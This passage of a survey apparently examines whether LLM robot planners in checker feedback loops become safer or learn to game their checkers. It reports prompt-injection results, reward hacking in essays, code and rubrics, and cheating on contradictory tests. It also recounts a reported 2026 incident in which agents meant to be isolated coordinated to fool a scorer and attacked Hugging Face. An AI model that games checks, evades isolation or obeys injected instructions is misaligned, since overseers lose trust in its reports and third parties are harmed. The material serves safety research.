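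Kim and colleagues note that a brief overload during contact can break an object or jam a part that the robot is inserting, even when the planned sequence is correct. They therefore separate evidence about plans from evidence about forces and contact, and warn that a plan that runs in a simulator may not be safe on a real robot. When an object's mass or a surface's friction is unknown, one partial remedy in their survey is to test the motion in several simulations with different values, but this covers only the properties that somebody thought to vary.

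### Feedback that misleads the planner

The planner in a feedback loop also has to decide how far to trust what it receives. LPS-BENCH compares two relevant kinds of attack. In *direct prompt injection*, the request itself contains text designed to override the agent's safety rules. In the other, the attacker hides a trigger in the environment, such as an instruction in a file the agent will read as it works.

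The models were safe in 38.58% of runs with direct injection and 27.34% with hidden triggers. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents reject suspicious requests but rely too much on misleading feedback from their environment. But the two sets contain different tasks, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the gap.

The models also differed widely, and five of the 13 account for the whole average gap. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest gap, with 98.5% of runs safe under direct injection and 43.1% safe with hidden triggers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe in about 94% of runs of both kinds, so the weakness is not inevitable. Several weaker models were unsafe in nearly every run of either kind.

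These were software agents facing deliberate attacks, while a household simulator's mistakes would normally be accidental. Still, a planner that accepts its simulator's report without checking it won't look for hazards the report leaves out.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Now suppose that the checker can recognise the hazards but sometimes makes mistakes. Let *s* be the chance that a draft is safe, *b* the chance that the checker accepts a safe draft, and *f* the chance that it accepts an unsafe one. For each draft, the checker accepts a safe plan with probability *sb*, accepts an unsafe plan with probability (1 − *s*)*f*, and otherwise rejects the draft. The unsafe share of accepted plans is therefore

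(1 − *s*)*f* / ((1 − *s*)*f* + *sb*)

If the drafts are independent, this share is the same in every round, but the chance that the checker accepts a draft within *K* rounds grows with *K*. That chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, the earlier formula for redrawing, with *p* now equal to *sb* + (1 − *s*)*f*.

A fairly good checker might accept 90% of safe plans and 10% of unsafe ones. On an easy task where 70% of drafts are safe, 4.5% of the plans it accepts are unsafe. On a hard task where only 5% of drafts are safe, 68% of the plans it accepts are unsafe. The table shows the percentage chance of each result.

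| | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy task:** safe plan accepted | 63.0 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
| Unsafe plan accepted | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Nothing accepted | 34.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| **Hard task:** safe plan accepted | 4.5 | 17.0 | 30.6 |
| Unsafe plan accepted | 9.5 | 35.9 | 64.5 |
| Nothing accepted | 86.0 | 47.0 | 4.9 |

The checker is equally accurate on both tasks. On the easy task, more rounds mostly turn rejections into safe plans. On the hard task, a 20-round loop nearly always returns a plan, but about two-thirds of those plans are unsafe.

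### Evidence from programs and mathematics

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) describe this limit for models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. They checked programs with the tests from HumanEval, a collection of short Python exercises, and used the much larger HumanEval+ test suite to decide which programs were correct. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program returned them with their decimals cut off, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

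Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were wrong more often. Some weak models therefore couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proved the same formula for independent attempts and extended it to tasks of varying difficulty. He also found that *f* rises with a model's ability. Only 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original HumanEval tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. For example, if every correct program passes, and the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, then with these values of *f* about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

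Critics can be much more lenient than the checker in the table. In data that Iyengar analysed, language-model judges accepted 93% of correct answers to mathematics problems and 51% of wrong ones. If a critic accepted safe and unsafe household plans at the same rates, 19% of the accepted plans would be unsafe on the easy task and 91% on the hard one. The household studies in earlier sections don't report *s*, *b* and *f*, so the real percentages could be higher or lower.

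### Why late acceptances deserve less trust

When a planner drafts each plan independently for a single task, a plan accepted in round ten is as likely to be safe as one accepted in round one. Across many tasks, plans accepted later are less likely to be safe, because the easy tasks finish early and the hard ones remain. Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of faulty programs rose with the number of attempts for this reason, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and more gradually for the Code Llama models.

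Suppose 90% of a robot's tasks are like the easy one above and 10% are like the hard one. The checker is the same for both.

| Round in which the checker first accepts a plan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks among those still open | 10% | 22% | 42% | 64% | 82% | 99.8% |
| Unsafe share of plans accepted in this round | 6% | 8% | 13% | 22% | 36% | 67% |
| Safe plans accepted for each unsafe one | 15.7 | 11.3 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

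*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that had passed an automatic test and found more wrong ones on problems that had needed more attempts. Language-model judges underestimated this issue.

The paper also gives a version of the formula in which the false share of accepted answers is the chance of a wrong answer times *f*, divided by the overall pass rate. Unlike *s*, the pass rate is easy to observe. If a test accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, about 2% of accepted answers are wrong on a problem where half of all attempts pass, and about 39% are wrong where only one attempt in twenty passes.

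### Adding more checkers

Several checkers can do better than one if they make different mistakes. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that when every checker must accept a plan and their errors are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the plan is safe by *b*/*f*, which is nine for the checker in the examples. On the hard task, the safe share of accepted plans would rise from 32% with one such checker to 81% with two and 97% with three. The planner would need an average of about seven drafts to get a plan past one checker, 20 for two and 27 for three.

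Checkers often miss the same errors. In the mathematics data, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently at their average rate, about 15% would have. Replacing a single judgement with a majority vote of nine slightly raised the share of wrong answers accepted in that data, from 51% to 53%. On a set of difficult science questions, majority voting cut that share by a quarter. Iyengar explains that a majority vote reinforces whatever verdict most judges give, so it helps only if most of them usually catch the error.

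For robots, this is a reason to combine checkers that use different information, such as a physics simulator and a camera that detects people. Two critics given the same summary of a simulated room would both miss the boiling water in the mug if the summary left it out.

### How feedback changes the odds

Revised plans aren't independent drafts, because the planner has seen what was wrong with the last one. Feedback can therefore change both *s* and *f*. The odds that an accepted plan is unsafe are

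((1 − *s*)/*s*) × (*f*/*b*)

so feedback makes accepted plans safer if it reduces the first factor by more than it raises the second.

On the hard task, if feedback raises the chance of a safe draft from 5% to 30%, the unsafe share of accepted plans falls from 68% to 21%. If feedback instead raises false acceptance from 10% to 30%, the unsafe share rises to 86%. If both happen, the share is 44%, still below the 68% from redrawing plans without feedback.

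False acceptance can rise even if the planner isn't trying to satisfy the checker. If the simulator doesn't record the boiling water in the mug, it may reject a dangerous plan only because the robot's hand is full. Once the planner corrects that error, the simulator accepts the plan, which is still dangerous. The same effect may help explain why GPT-4.1-Mini's unsafe successes in VestaBench rose once it received the simulator's responses. A planner that adapts to what the checker measures can raise false acceptance further.

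### When to stop and ask a person

Each rejection is evidence that the task is hard. Stroebl and colleagues capture this in a simple model with easy and hard tasks, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The language model writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, and the tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Overall, 42% of the tasks are hard, but among tasks whose first program fails the tests, 83% are hard.

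The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong program does compared with the benefit of a correct one. With these values, the limit is three attempts if the harm is 0.7 times the benefit, two if they are equal, and one if the harm is twice the benefit. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the model shouldn't attempt the task at all. These limits ignore computing costs, so they come entirely from the risk of accepting a wrong program.

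The same reasoning applies to the robot with 90% easy tasks. If an unsafe plan does five times as much harm as a safe one does good, another round is worthwhile only while the checker accepts more than five safe plans for each unsafe one. According to the last row of the earlier table, the robot should stop after three rounds and hand the task to a person, or after two if the harm is ten times as great. Asking for help also takes somebody's time, which would justify stopping slightly later.

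A stricter checker would allow more rounds, but it would also reject more safe plans, which is a problem when the agent has few attempts. In one set of software repairs that Iyengar analysed, the agent fixed 32.5% of the problems with a single attempt and no checker. When a checker could reject that attempt, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the agent could not try again after a mistaken rejection.

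The limit should probably be part of the program that runs the loop, because language models are poor at judging when to ask a human. Chen and colleagues told their agents to pause for human confirmation when a request was ambiguous or the stakes were high. The gains were small and inconsistent, and the agents often carried on with their own assumptions.

A round limit doesn't protect against a hazard that the checker can't detect at all. For a task with such a hazard, *f* is 1, so the checker may accept an unsafe plan in the first round, before any rejections indicate that the task is hard.

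## Do planners learn to satisfy the checker instead of the goal?

Language models can learn to satisfy a checker without meeting the goal behind it. They have done so with essay grades, software tests and the scoring of evaluations. It is much less certain that household planners do the same with simulators. Only three of the studies below trained or guided a planner using a simulator or plan verifier, and all three found improvements on the kinds of task used in training. None of them gave a planner repeated feedback from a flawed simulator and then judged its plans with a better one. The evidence of gaming comes from essays, code, written answers and software agents, so applying it to robots is an inference.

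### How feedback turns a test into a target

An unsafe plan can pass an imperfect checker even if the planner never adapts to the checker, as the previous section explained. Feedback lets the planner adapt because it shows what the checker measures.

Suppose a checker requires a knife to end up at least a metre from any person. The planner leaves the knife on a counter 75 centimetres from a child, and the checker reports the distance and the limit. The planner could put the knife in a closed drawer, or it could slide the knife 30 centimetres farther along the counter, where the child can still reach it by taking one step. Both plans pass, but the second is reward hacking, because it corrects the measurement and leaves the danger in place. The planner can do this without intending to deceive, because the feedback was about distance and sliding the knife is the smallest edit that changes it.

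During this exchange, the planner's parameters stay fixed while failed plans and error messages accumulate in its prompt, so researchers call the result *in-context reward hacking*. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on code generation, applies the term to any model that exploits vague or faulty feedback while revising its work. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, uses it more narrowly, associating it with loops in which one model both writes and judges. Only the broader definition covers a planner working with a simulator.

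### Essays that improved only for their own judge

The idea goes back to two papers from 2024. In one of them, *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Alexander Pan and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite tweets to make them more engaging. In tests with simulated humans, the tweets also became more toxic. This could happen even if the engagement score were perfectly accurate, because the loop didn't measure toxicity.

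Feedback about task completion could affect a household planner in the same way. In VestaBench, GPT-4.1-Mini had more unsafe successes once it received the simulator's responses, but it also had more safe successes, so it may simply have finished more tasks.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) examined the score itself, starting with 23 college application essays written by people. One language model played both author and judge, with a different prompt for each role. The judge graded the essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested improvements, the author rewrote it, and the cycle repeated five times. Three human annotators then graded each version using the same rubric. No annotator saw two versions from the same series, so none could reward an essay just for having changed.

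The GPT-3.5 judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. Over the editing rounds, the judge's scores rose far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. To test whether GPT-3.5 was simply a generous grader, Pan and colleagues also had it grade each essay in a fresh conversation, without the earlier drafts and comments. Its scores then stayed close to the human ones, so the model was a reasonable judge without the editing history.

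They also varied how much history the author and the judge received, giving each role either one or three previous rounds. When both had the same history, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When one role had three rounds and the other had one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The amount of history can't be the whole explanation, because these unequal pairs had more history in total than the pair that shared a single round. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misinterpret the rubric in the same way.

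The effect was weaker with GPT-4. Its scores were also inflated, but the human annotators judged that its essays improved in the later rounds. The effect also varied across the rubric. GPT-3.5's scores and the human scores agreed strongly only on grammar and punctuation, where both kept rising. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or declined in the last few.

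That pattern may explain why self-critique worked so much better for Bohnet and colleagues in Blocksworld. Their critic checked each action against written preconditions, which is much more like checking punctuation than judging a writer's voice. Judging whether a kitchen is safe could be closer to judging voice, unless the critic has specific hazards to look for.

The essay experiment is a reason to give a planner's critic a fresh prompt in each round. PerceptTwin does something like this, since its critic receives the task and a summary of what changed in the room. None of the household studies covered here compared a critic that shares the planner's history with one that doesn't. The essay experiment used only 23 essays and two older models, so the size of the effect in current planners is unknown.

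### Passing tests that no honest solution can pass

Researchers can measure gaming more directly in software. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the instructions. One task is to write a function that counts certain whole numbers within a range. The correct count for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions over the tests, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model can therefore pass only by cheating, for example by writing a program that recognises the test's input and returns 3.

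GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks when the researchers altered one expected result in problems from SWE-bench, a collection of faults in real software projects. It passed 54% when they instead added a second test that contradicted the first. On short self-contained problems with one altered result, it passed only 2.9%.

The agents could submit up to ten times and received feedback on each failure. Repeated submissions increased both honest repair and cheating. Averaged over the models, the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the contradictory ones rose from 33% to 38%. The two rates come from different versions of the tasks, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

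It also accounted for only a small part of the cheating, since the rate was already 33% with a single submission. These agents could read the test files before they began. A household planner usually can't read the simulator's code, so it may learn about the checker mainly from feedback and any rules in its prompt.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. The same trade-off applies to robots, because the detailed error messages that help a planner fix its plans also show it what will satisfy the checker.

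Allowing the agent to stop worked better for some models. When GPT-5 could flag a faulty task for a person and end the run, its cheating rate on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9%. The rate for another OpenAI model, o3, fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Stricter instructions also reduced GPT-5's cheating on the short problems with contradictory tests, from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under the strictest ones.

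These results support the instruction in VIRF's diagnostic report to abort when no safe plan exists. Without that option, a planner with an impossible task can avoid failure only by finding a plan that the checker wrongly accepts.

More capable models generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench, whereas GPT-4 inflated its essay scores less than GPT-3.5 did. These findings are compatible because the inflated scores came from poor judgement, which a stronger model has less of, but getting past a contradictory test takes skill. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, perhaps because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the software. Greater ability doesn't always lead to more cheating, though, since newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

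### What newer agents have done

All the models in ImpossibleBench date from 2025 or earlier. In *COBALT*, more recent models received results from faulty tests while they revised their programs. They could change their own code but not the tests, and the paper reports a considerable number of cases in which they followed the wrong feedback and departed from the intended behaviour. This setup is closer to a planner's position, because a planner can't edit its simulator either. If a simulator wrongly reports that a closed cabinet blocks the robot's path, the planner may leave the cabinet open to get the plan accepted.

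Agents with access to files have more ways to mislead an evaluation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents whose workspace still contained results from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. They scored 47 out of 47 (100%) on contract-analysis tests, compared with 68.1% in a clean workspace without tools.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much larger case. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI to examine an incident from July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill that mistakenly included some impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to communicate, most of them after receiving impossible tasks. They cooperated on ways to fool the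 program that scored the test. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR, they seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The agents expected the scorer to check how they had reached each answer as well as the answer itself. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check on how they reached it, so much of the agents' work went into satisfying a requirement that didn't exist. An agent can optimise for what it believes a checker tests, even when that belief is wrong.

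METR analysed only the agents that took part in these exchanges, a small minority of those OpenAI had started, so its report doesn't show how often agents behave this way. These agents were also hacking agents that could run commands on a computer. A planner that can only choose from "pick up", "open" and "put down" can't do anything similar, although it might still write plans that exploit a weakness in its simulator.

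### When the checker's verdicts train the model

A planner that games a checker in one conversation starts the next task unchanged, unless the checker's scores are also used to train it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, the checker scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If a shortcut earns a high score, the model becomes more likely to use it in later tasks too.

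Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three methods that can lead to reward hacking: changing a model's parameters, selecting among its outputs, and revising a prompt that persists between tasks. Wahi argues that none is always the most vulnerable, because vulnerability depends on where the scoring errors are and which behaviours each method can reach. For example, selecting among a planner's drafts can exploit an error only if one of the drafts triggers it, but training can gradually make such drafts common.

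In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was rewarded when another language model answered questions about its solutions favourably. Accuracy rose at first, but late in training it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions. Using true answers for as few as 1% of the prompts prevented this drop. If the same held for planners, carefully checking a small share of plans could protect against a weak critic, but nobody has tested this in a kitchen.

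*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that models trained to satisfy a written rubric increasingly wrote that their answers met it, even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. The language-model judge could still give these answers high scores. A household critic that reads a planner's comments might similarly accept "the area is clear of people" in a plan that includes no step to look.

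The closest case to an agent gaming a simulator comes from *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark that tests software agents in simulated environments. Its developers trained an agent using the benchmark's own verifier as the reward. On some search tasks, the agent learned to produce output that caused the verifier's language-model judge to pass wrong answers. Adding a check on the output's style stopped this. Because the fault was in the judge, the case is little evidence about gaming a simulator's physics or state rules.

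### Training a robot planner on formal verdicts

Some planning checkers give exact verdicts, unlike essay judges and rubric judges. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained planners with VAL, the sound plan checker from the Blocksworld experiments. They used four formal planning domains and added safety rules to each: stacking blocks, ferrying cars, moving objects with a two-gripper robot, and tightening nuts. In one problem, a particular gripper may never carry anything, as if it were damaged. In another, the robot must tighten the nuts in a set order.

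In the supervised stage, the model learned to reproduce plans written by a conventional planning program. VAL had confirmed that each plan reached the goal and obeyed the rules. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model wrote eight plans for each problem. VAL's verdict determined each plan's reward, and training made the model more likely to write plans like those with above-average rewards for that problem.

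| VAL's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|
| Goal reached, no rule broken | 1 |
| No rule broken, goal not reached | −0.4 to −0.1 |
| Precondition failed | −0.6 to −0.3 |
| Safety rule broken | −0.9 to −0.6 |
| Plan unreadable | −1 |

An unsafe plan that succeeds earns at most −0.6 under this scheme, less than a harmless plan that fails. Rewarding completion alone would give the unsafe plan full credit, and this scheme removes that incentive.

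A plan that breaks no rule but misses the goal earns a higher reward the more goal conditions it meets. A plan that fails a precondition or breaks a safety rule earns a higher reward the later this happens. Fan and colleagues measure how late it happens against the length of the correct plan, to keep the model from raising its reward by writing shorter plans. Suppose the correct plan has 12 steps, and the model writes a four-step plan whose third step fails a precondition. The model's plan has got a quarter of the way and earns −0.525. Measured against its own length, it would have got three quarters of the way and earned −0.375.

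They say that a worse kind of failure always earns less, but their published ranges don't quite ensure this. A plan that fails a precondition near the end can earn −0.3, which is more than the −0.4 earned by a plan that breaks no rule but achieves none of its goals. The range for safety violations doesn't overlap with the ranges above it, so this flaw doesn't reward unsafe plans.

The test set had 50 new problems in each domain. For each of the two models trained on all four domains, the table shows total numbers of plans out of 200.

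| | Untrained | After supervised stage | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B:** goal reached, no rule broken | 2 | 174 | 191 |
| Safety rule broken | 23 | 8 | 1 |
| Precondition failed | 120 | 16 | 8 |
| Goal not reached | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Unreadable | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| **Llama 8B:** goal reached, no rule broken | 0 | 144 | 171 |
| Safety rule broken | 8 | 13 | 4 |
| Precondition failed | 81 | 36 | 22 |
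| Goal not reached | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Unreadable | 111 | 0 | 0 |

The supervised stage supplied most of the successes. It also appears to have made Llama less safe, but each plan gets only one label, and nearly all of Llama's untrained plans were unreadable or failed a precondition before they could break a safety rule. Reinforcement learning then reduced both precondition failures and safety violations. More plans ran to the end, so earlier failures can't explain the drop in violations. Judged by the written rules, this is a safety gain.

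The violation counts are small, however, and Fan and colleagues did not compare reinforcement learning with an equal amount of extra supervised training. They also did not train a version on task completion alone, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the safety part of the reward.

The trained Qwen model solved 95.5% of the problems on its own and 97.5% when a program called SafePilot could return errors and request another plan. The untrained model solved 25% with SafePilot. In these domains, training on the checker's verdicts and on correct plans raised the success rate much more than retrying did.

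### Was the test independent of the reward?

Fan and colleagues used VAL's classification of plans for both the rewards and the test results. The test problems were new, so the model can't have just memorised answers. But if the rules omit a hazard, a plan that creates it counts as safe in both training and testing.

The shared checker matters less than a shared language-model judge would, because VAL is sound and the model can't trick it into passing a plan that breaks the written rules. The only limitation is that the score doesn't measure dangers outside those rules. In a demonstration with a real robot arm, a sequence that broke a stacking rule caused a collision, while the trained model's plan didn't. This suggests that the rule corresponds to a physical hazard, but the demonstration covered only one task.

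The paper's claim that safety generalises to new safety properties also needs qualifying, because the test problems came from the same four domains as the training problems. When Fan and colleagues gave Qwen the problems in English instead of the formal language, its successes fell from 191 to 168 and its safety violations rose from 1 to 8, the same number as after the supervised stage with formal input. Household instructions usually come in English, so this result is more relevant to home robots than the 95.5%.

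In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model on ten formal domains, first on correct plans and then on VAL's verdicts. The model wrote valid plans for 78.1% of new problems in those domains, but solved none of 500 problems in two domains it had never seen. Versions with only supervised training also scored zero in those two domains, so training on VAL's verdicts did not cause the failure or fix it.

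On the unfamiliar problems, the model's plans mostly respected preconditions but looped without reaching the goal. Belcamino and colleagues saw the same looping in models that had never received a reward, so it probably wasn't caused by the reward, even though the reward gave a small positive score to executable plans that failed to reach the goal. A larger model might generalise better, and these domains had no safety rules. Still, the result is a reason not to expect safe behaviour in a new kind of task just because training worked in familiar ones.

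### Learning to predict collisions

In *Safe Planner*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to train a separate safety module and left the planner, GPT-4V, unchanged. They ran a robot's basic skills in many randomly arranged scenes and counted the collisions. The module learned to predict that count from images for each combination of skill and object. During a task, the module ranks the options by safety, and the planner receives the ranking in words, for example that picking up the bowl is safest and picking up the apple is second safest. After each skill, the planner receives an image of the new scene and a new ranking.

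In one task on a real table, the robot has to move a box of strawberries that is under a tomato can. Without the module, the planner picks up the box directly and knocks into the cans, whereas with it the planner moves the tomato can away first.

This design gives the module little incentive to game its training objective, which rewards accurate predictions and treats predicting too few collisions as just as much an error as predicting too many. The planner could still choose actions that the module wrongly ranks as safe, but it is never trained to look for them.

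Li and colleagues tested the system in six simulated settings, with 100 runs in each. Adding the module reduced the average number of collisions by 20% to 46%. The success rate fell by at most seven percentage points, and in one setting it rose by three. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to longer plans, since moving obstacles adds steps that can fail. Two versions of the module that failed to learn accurate predictions made almost no difference in the hardest setting, so the benefit seems to depend on the predictions and not just on telling the planner to think about safety.

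These simulated tests used the same collision count as the module's training. For the test on a real robot arm, Li and colleagues instead looked at the table after each run and added one point for every unrelated object that had moved and two for every one that had fallen over. They also used a different type of robot and did no further training.

| Objects on the table | Collision score without module | With module | Success without module | With module |
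|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0% | 70% |

The lower scores on a second measure are better evidence against gaming than anything in the SafeGen-LLM tests. But they come from only ten runs per setting, and the score misses collisions that leave an object where it was. Here again, failure can look like caution. Without the module, the robot never completed the task with seven objects, yet its collision score was half its score with five.

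Both measures are about objects, so a plan that swings the robot's arm towards a person's face could score perfectly if the robot touches nothing.

### Does a sound and complete checker leave anything to exploit?

Reward hacking is arguably a fault in checkers. If a checker passes exactly those plans that reach the goal safely, then any plan that satisfies it also achieves the goal safely. Such a checker needs a sound verifier, a complete specification and an accurate model of the world. The kitchen rules and simulators in earlier sections don't meet all of those conditions.

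In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much each departure from a perfect checker matters. Their small language models, with about four billion parameters, explained decisions instead of writing plans. A set of rules allowed or blocked a software agent's action based on ten facts, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination of the data, and the model had to name the facts that determined the decision. The facts can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to work out exactly which ones mattered in each case.

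The researchers could therefore train the same model with a perfect checker or with various faulty ones, and follow the true score throughout. It started at 0.731, and the table shows where it ended on rule sets the model had not seen in training. Two numbers mean that the researchers repeated the run.

| What the checker rewarded | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Naming the right facts (perfect checker) | 0.838, 0.905 |
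| Naming enough facts to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Naming the relevant facts, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.692 |
| Stating the right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.714 |
| Naming the right facts, according to rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Naming the right facts, according to a language-model judge | 0.865 |

The perfect checker led to real improvement on new cases, as the reply predicts. The checker in the second row led to gaming because it tested only whether the listed facts were enough to settle the decision, and a long enough list always passes that test. In the first run, the model learned to list more facts, and the checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. One explanation from late in training listed eight facts when three would have been correct.

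A plan checker could go wrong in the same way if it rewarded precautions without penalising unnecessary ones. The planner might then score well by washing every plate and moving every object, even though this would add dozens of steps in which something could break.

The missing rule did no measurable harm, although one might expect any gap in the specification to invite exploitation. Arunkumar and colleagues explain that the checker still ranked better explanations above worse ones most of the time. Training depends mainly on those rankings because it compares several answers to the same problem. The language-model judge also ranked answers well and did no measurable harm in its single run. By contrast, the checkers that led to padding gave high scores to bad answers that the model could easily produce.

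Missing hazard rules in a kitchen are most worrying when the dangerous action is also the easy one, because the planner may then learn to game the checker. If no rule forbids leaving the fridge open, closing the door takes an extra step and earns no reward, so training that favours short plans would teach the planner to leave it open. Throwing a plate into the sink is similarly quicker than carrying it there. But a planner gains nothing by storing bleach beside vinegar, so it has no reason to learn to do that even if no rule forbids it.

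The experiment only partly supports this argument about plans. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated it with other software and another model, the checker that rewarded long lists again lowered the true score in all ten runs, clearly in seven of them. But the drop was less than half as large as before, and they could not explain why. Their largest models were also far smaller than those in most current planning systems.

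A model can also stop learning if the checker gives every answer the same score. In the same experiment, the checker that scored only the decision soon gave every answer full marks, even when the reasons were poor. This left the model with no better and worse answers to compare, so it learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. A household checker with a few easy rules could likewise give every plan full marks while its rules still missed many hazards.

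The reply also depends on the planner being unable to affect the checker. That is a reasonable assumption for a planner that returns a list of household actions to a simulator on another machine, but less so for a software agent that can edit files or reach other computers, as the July incident showed. Proving that the checker's logic is correct gives little protection if such an agent can alter the checker, its inputs or its record of the result.

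## How can a real safety gain be told from a gamed checker?

The loop's own checker can't show whether a safety gain is real, because the planner revises its plans to satisfy that checker. Researchers need a second test, withheld from the planner, and comparison groups that show what would have happened without feedback. Nobody seems to have run the whole experiment described below on household planners, but researchers have used most of its parts separately, mainly to test coding agents.

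### Five arms at the same cost

An experiment could use 300 simulated household tasks that a robot can complete safely. Every arm would use the same planner, tasks and starting scenes. The planner's prompt would always include a written safety standard, with rules such as "don't leave a knife where a child can reach it". Each arm after the first would add one thing to the arm before it.

| Arm | What happens | What a difference from the row above measures |
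|---|---|---|
| Single draft | The planner writes one plan, which runs unchecked | (starting point) |
| Gate alone | The checker blocks the plan or lets it run | Rejecting plans |
| Independent redraws | After a rejection, the planner starts again from the original prompt | Extra attempts |
| Task feedback | The planner also sees its failed plans and their task errors, such as "hand is not free" | Knowing why a plan wouldn't work |
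| Task and hazard feedback | The planner also sees the hazards that the checker found | Knowing why a plan is dangerous |

The last four arms share one checker, which tests for both task errors and hazards. In the task-feedback arm, the checker still rejects a dangerous plan but doesn't name the danger. If it accepted dangerous plans in that arm, the last two arms would differ in which plans they block as well as in the feedback they give.

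Each arm gets the same token budget per task, covering both the planner and the critic. Redraw prompts are shorter, so the redraw arm can usually produce more drafts. In the first two arms, the planner can use the budget to reason for longer before it writes its only plan. If it stops early, the researchers should report how many tokens it used.

### Counting outcomes after every round

After each round, the researchers count the four outcomes as if the loop had stopped there, running each accepted plan and recording any task without one as a safe failure. They then divide the safe failures into plans that ran but didn't complete the task, tasks the planner refused, and tasks for which the checker blocked every plan. Since all 300 tasks have a safe solution, refused and blocked tasks are both over-refusals.

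These counts would reveal a planner that looks safer only because it does less. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) made a similar check by giving ordinary requests to three software agents after adding safety rules to their prompts. The agents' average score for completing these requests fell by only about 5%, so widespread refusal is unlikely to explain the safety gain.

The researchers should also keep each task's latest draft, even if the checker rejected it, and score it later. If these drafts become safer from round to round, the planner is writing better plans. If only the released plans become safer, the gain comes from the checker filtering out unsafe ones. Scoring only the rejected drafts would be misleading, because in later rounds most of them come from hard tasks.

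### A checker that the planner never sees

A *held-out checker* scores the plans after all the runs finish. Its rules should come from different people and documents than those of the loop's checker, and if it uses a language model, that model should differ from the loop's critic. But both checkers must enforce the same written standard, or the planner could fail for breaking a rule it had no access to.

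For the knife rule, the loop's checker might use the one-metre limit from the previous section, while the held-out checker calculates whether a child standing anywhere on the floor could reach the knife. A plan that slides the knife along the counter would then pass the first check and fail the second.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features. In a database task, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test required both in one query. The hidden tests added no new requirements, and each task came with a reference program that passed both sets. A household version could include one plan per task that satisfies both checkers.

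The agents nearly always scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, the average gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

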